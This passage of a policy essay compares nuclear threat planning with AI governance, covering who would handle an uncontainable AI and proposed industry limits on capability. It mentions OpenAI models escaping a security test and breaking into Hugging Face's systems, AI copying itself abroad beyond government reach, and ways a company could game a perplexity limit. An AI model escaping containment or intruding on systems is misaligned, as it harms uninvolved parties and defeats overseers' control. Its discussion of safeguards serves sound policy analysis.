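The NRC also wrote that it never intended the DBT to cover the worst case, because there is "no theoretical limit to what attack scenarios can be conceived". It considered only tactics that attackers had used, discussed or trained for, which gives the plants a task they can finish. This rule would be a poor way to choose tactics for an AI attacker, which may not need to discuss a new method with anyone or train for it where an intelligence agency could notice.

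### Who would answer for AI

A power plant's owner can at least name the organisations that are supposed to stop an attack by aircraft, such as the air force. AI developers have something similar for one kind of threat, attacks by the most capable foreign states. RAND expected that protecting a model from these states would probably require help from the national security community.

It is harder to say who would deal with an AI that its developer can't contain. A government has powers that a company lacks, such as cutting off electricity, ordering other companies to disconnect their systems and asking foreign governments for help. But it may not have a more capable AI or better experts than the developer, and an AI that has copied itself abroad may be beyond its reach. If a government accepted responsibility for such threats without preparing for them, dividing duties between it and the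 company would give false reassurance.

Some of the harm would also fall on people who had no part in the decision. When OpenAI's models got out of a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face had not chosen the model, the test or the safeguards.

Unlike a nuclear operator, which can't control how strong terrorists will be, an AI developer can decide how capable to make its next model. If neither the developer nor the government could handle an AI above a certain level, they could agree that nobody should build one yet.

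### Limits on the gap itself

OpenAI's leaders proposed something like this on 30 November 2026. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up. Their reason applies even to an AI with good intentions: "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The limits could loosen as people become more confident in safety methods and more capable themselves.

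The companies would need a shared way to measure how capable a model is. A week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Jakub Pachocki had suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability, p, to each word that actually comes next:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

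If the model gives every correct word a probability of 1/20, its perplexity is 20, as if it were choosing blindly among 20 words. A model that gives them 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. Better predictors score lower, so a limit would set a minimum score. Perplexity is easy to calculate, and a company could report it without revealing how it built the model.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's scores four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company might game the limit by making its model's predictions slightly less confident. If the model gave the right word a probability of 60% instead of 80% but still ranked it first, its perplexity would rise although it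 was no less capable. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company close to the limit could keep building more capable agents while its score stayed the same.

These are serious objections to using perplexity alone, but not to having a limit. The companies could combine several measures, though each would probably need the same scrutiny. Herley's problem would also return once a limit was in force, because if every company kept to it and nothing went wrong, nobody would know whether it had prevented a disaster or been unnecessary. Altman and Brockman want to loosen the limits as confidence grows, so the companies should agree beforehand on which test results would justify doing so.

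Earlier in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Developers of the most advanced AI would have to assess the risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next. Amodei opposes a general pause.

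The waiting period would give outsiders time to test a model before it influenced its successor, which a limit on scores alone wouldn't do. But it may be too short for a company to act on what those outsiders find. Even the SL5 task force allows three to six months to switch to that level of security, so a company that learned on the last day that it needed SL5 would still be months away from it.

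According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. Large developers can pay for assessments and resident evaluators more easily than small ones, so the concern is reasonable even if the tests are good. In the NRC's case, the industry had pushed for weaker requirements rather than stronger ones. GAO advised the NRC to keep the people who assess the threat apart from those who hear the industry's objections, and to publish the criteria for deciding which threats a company has to meet. That advice would apply to AI as well.
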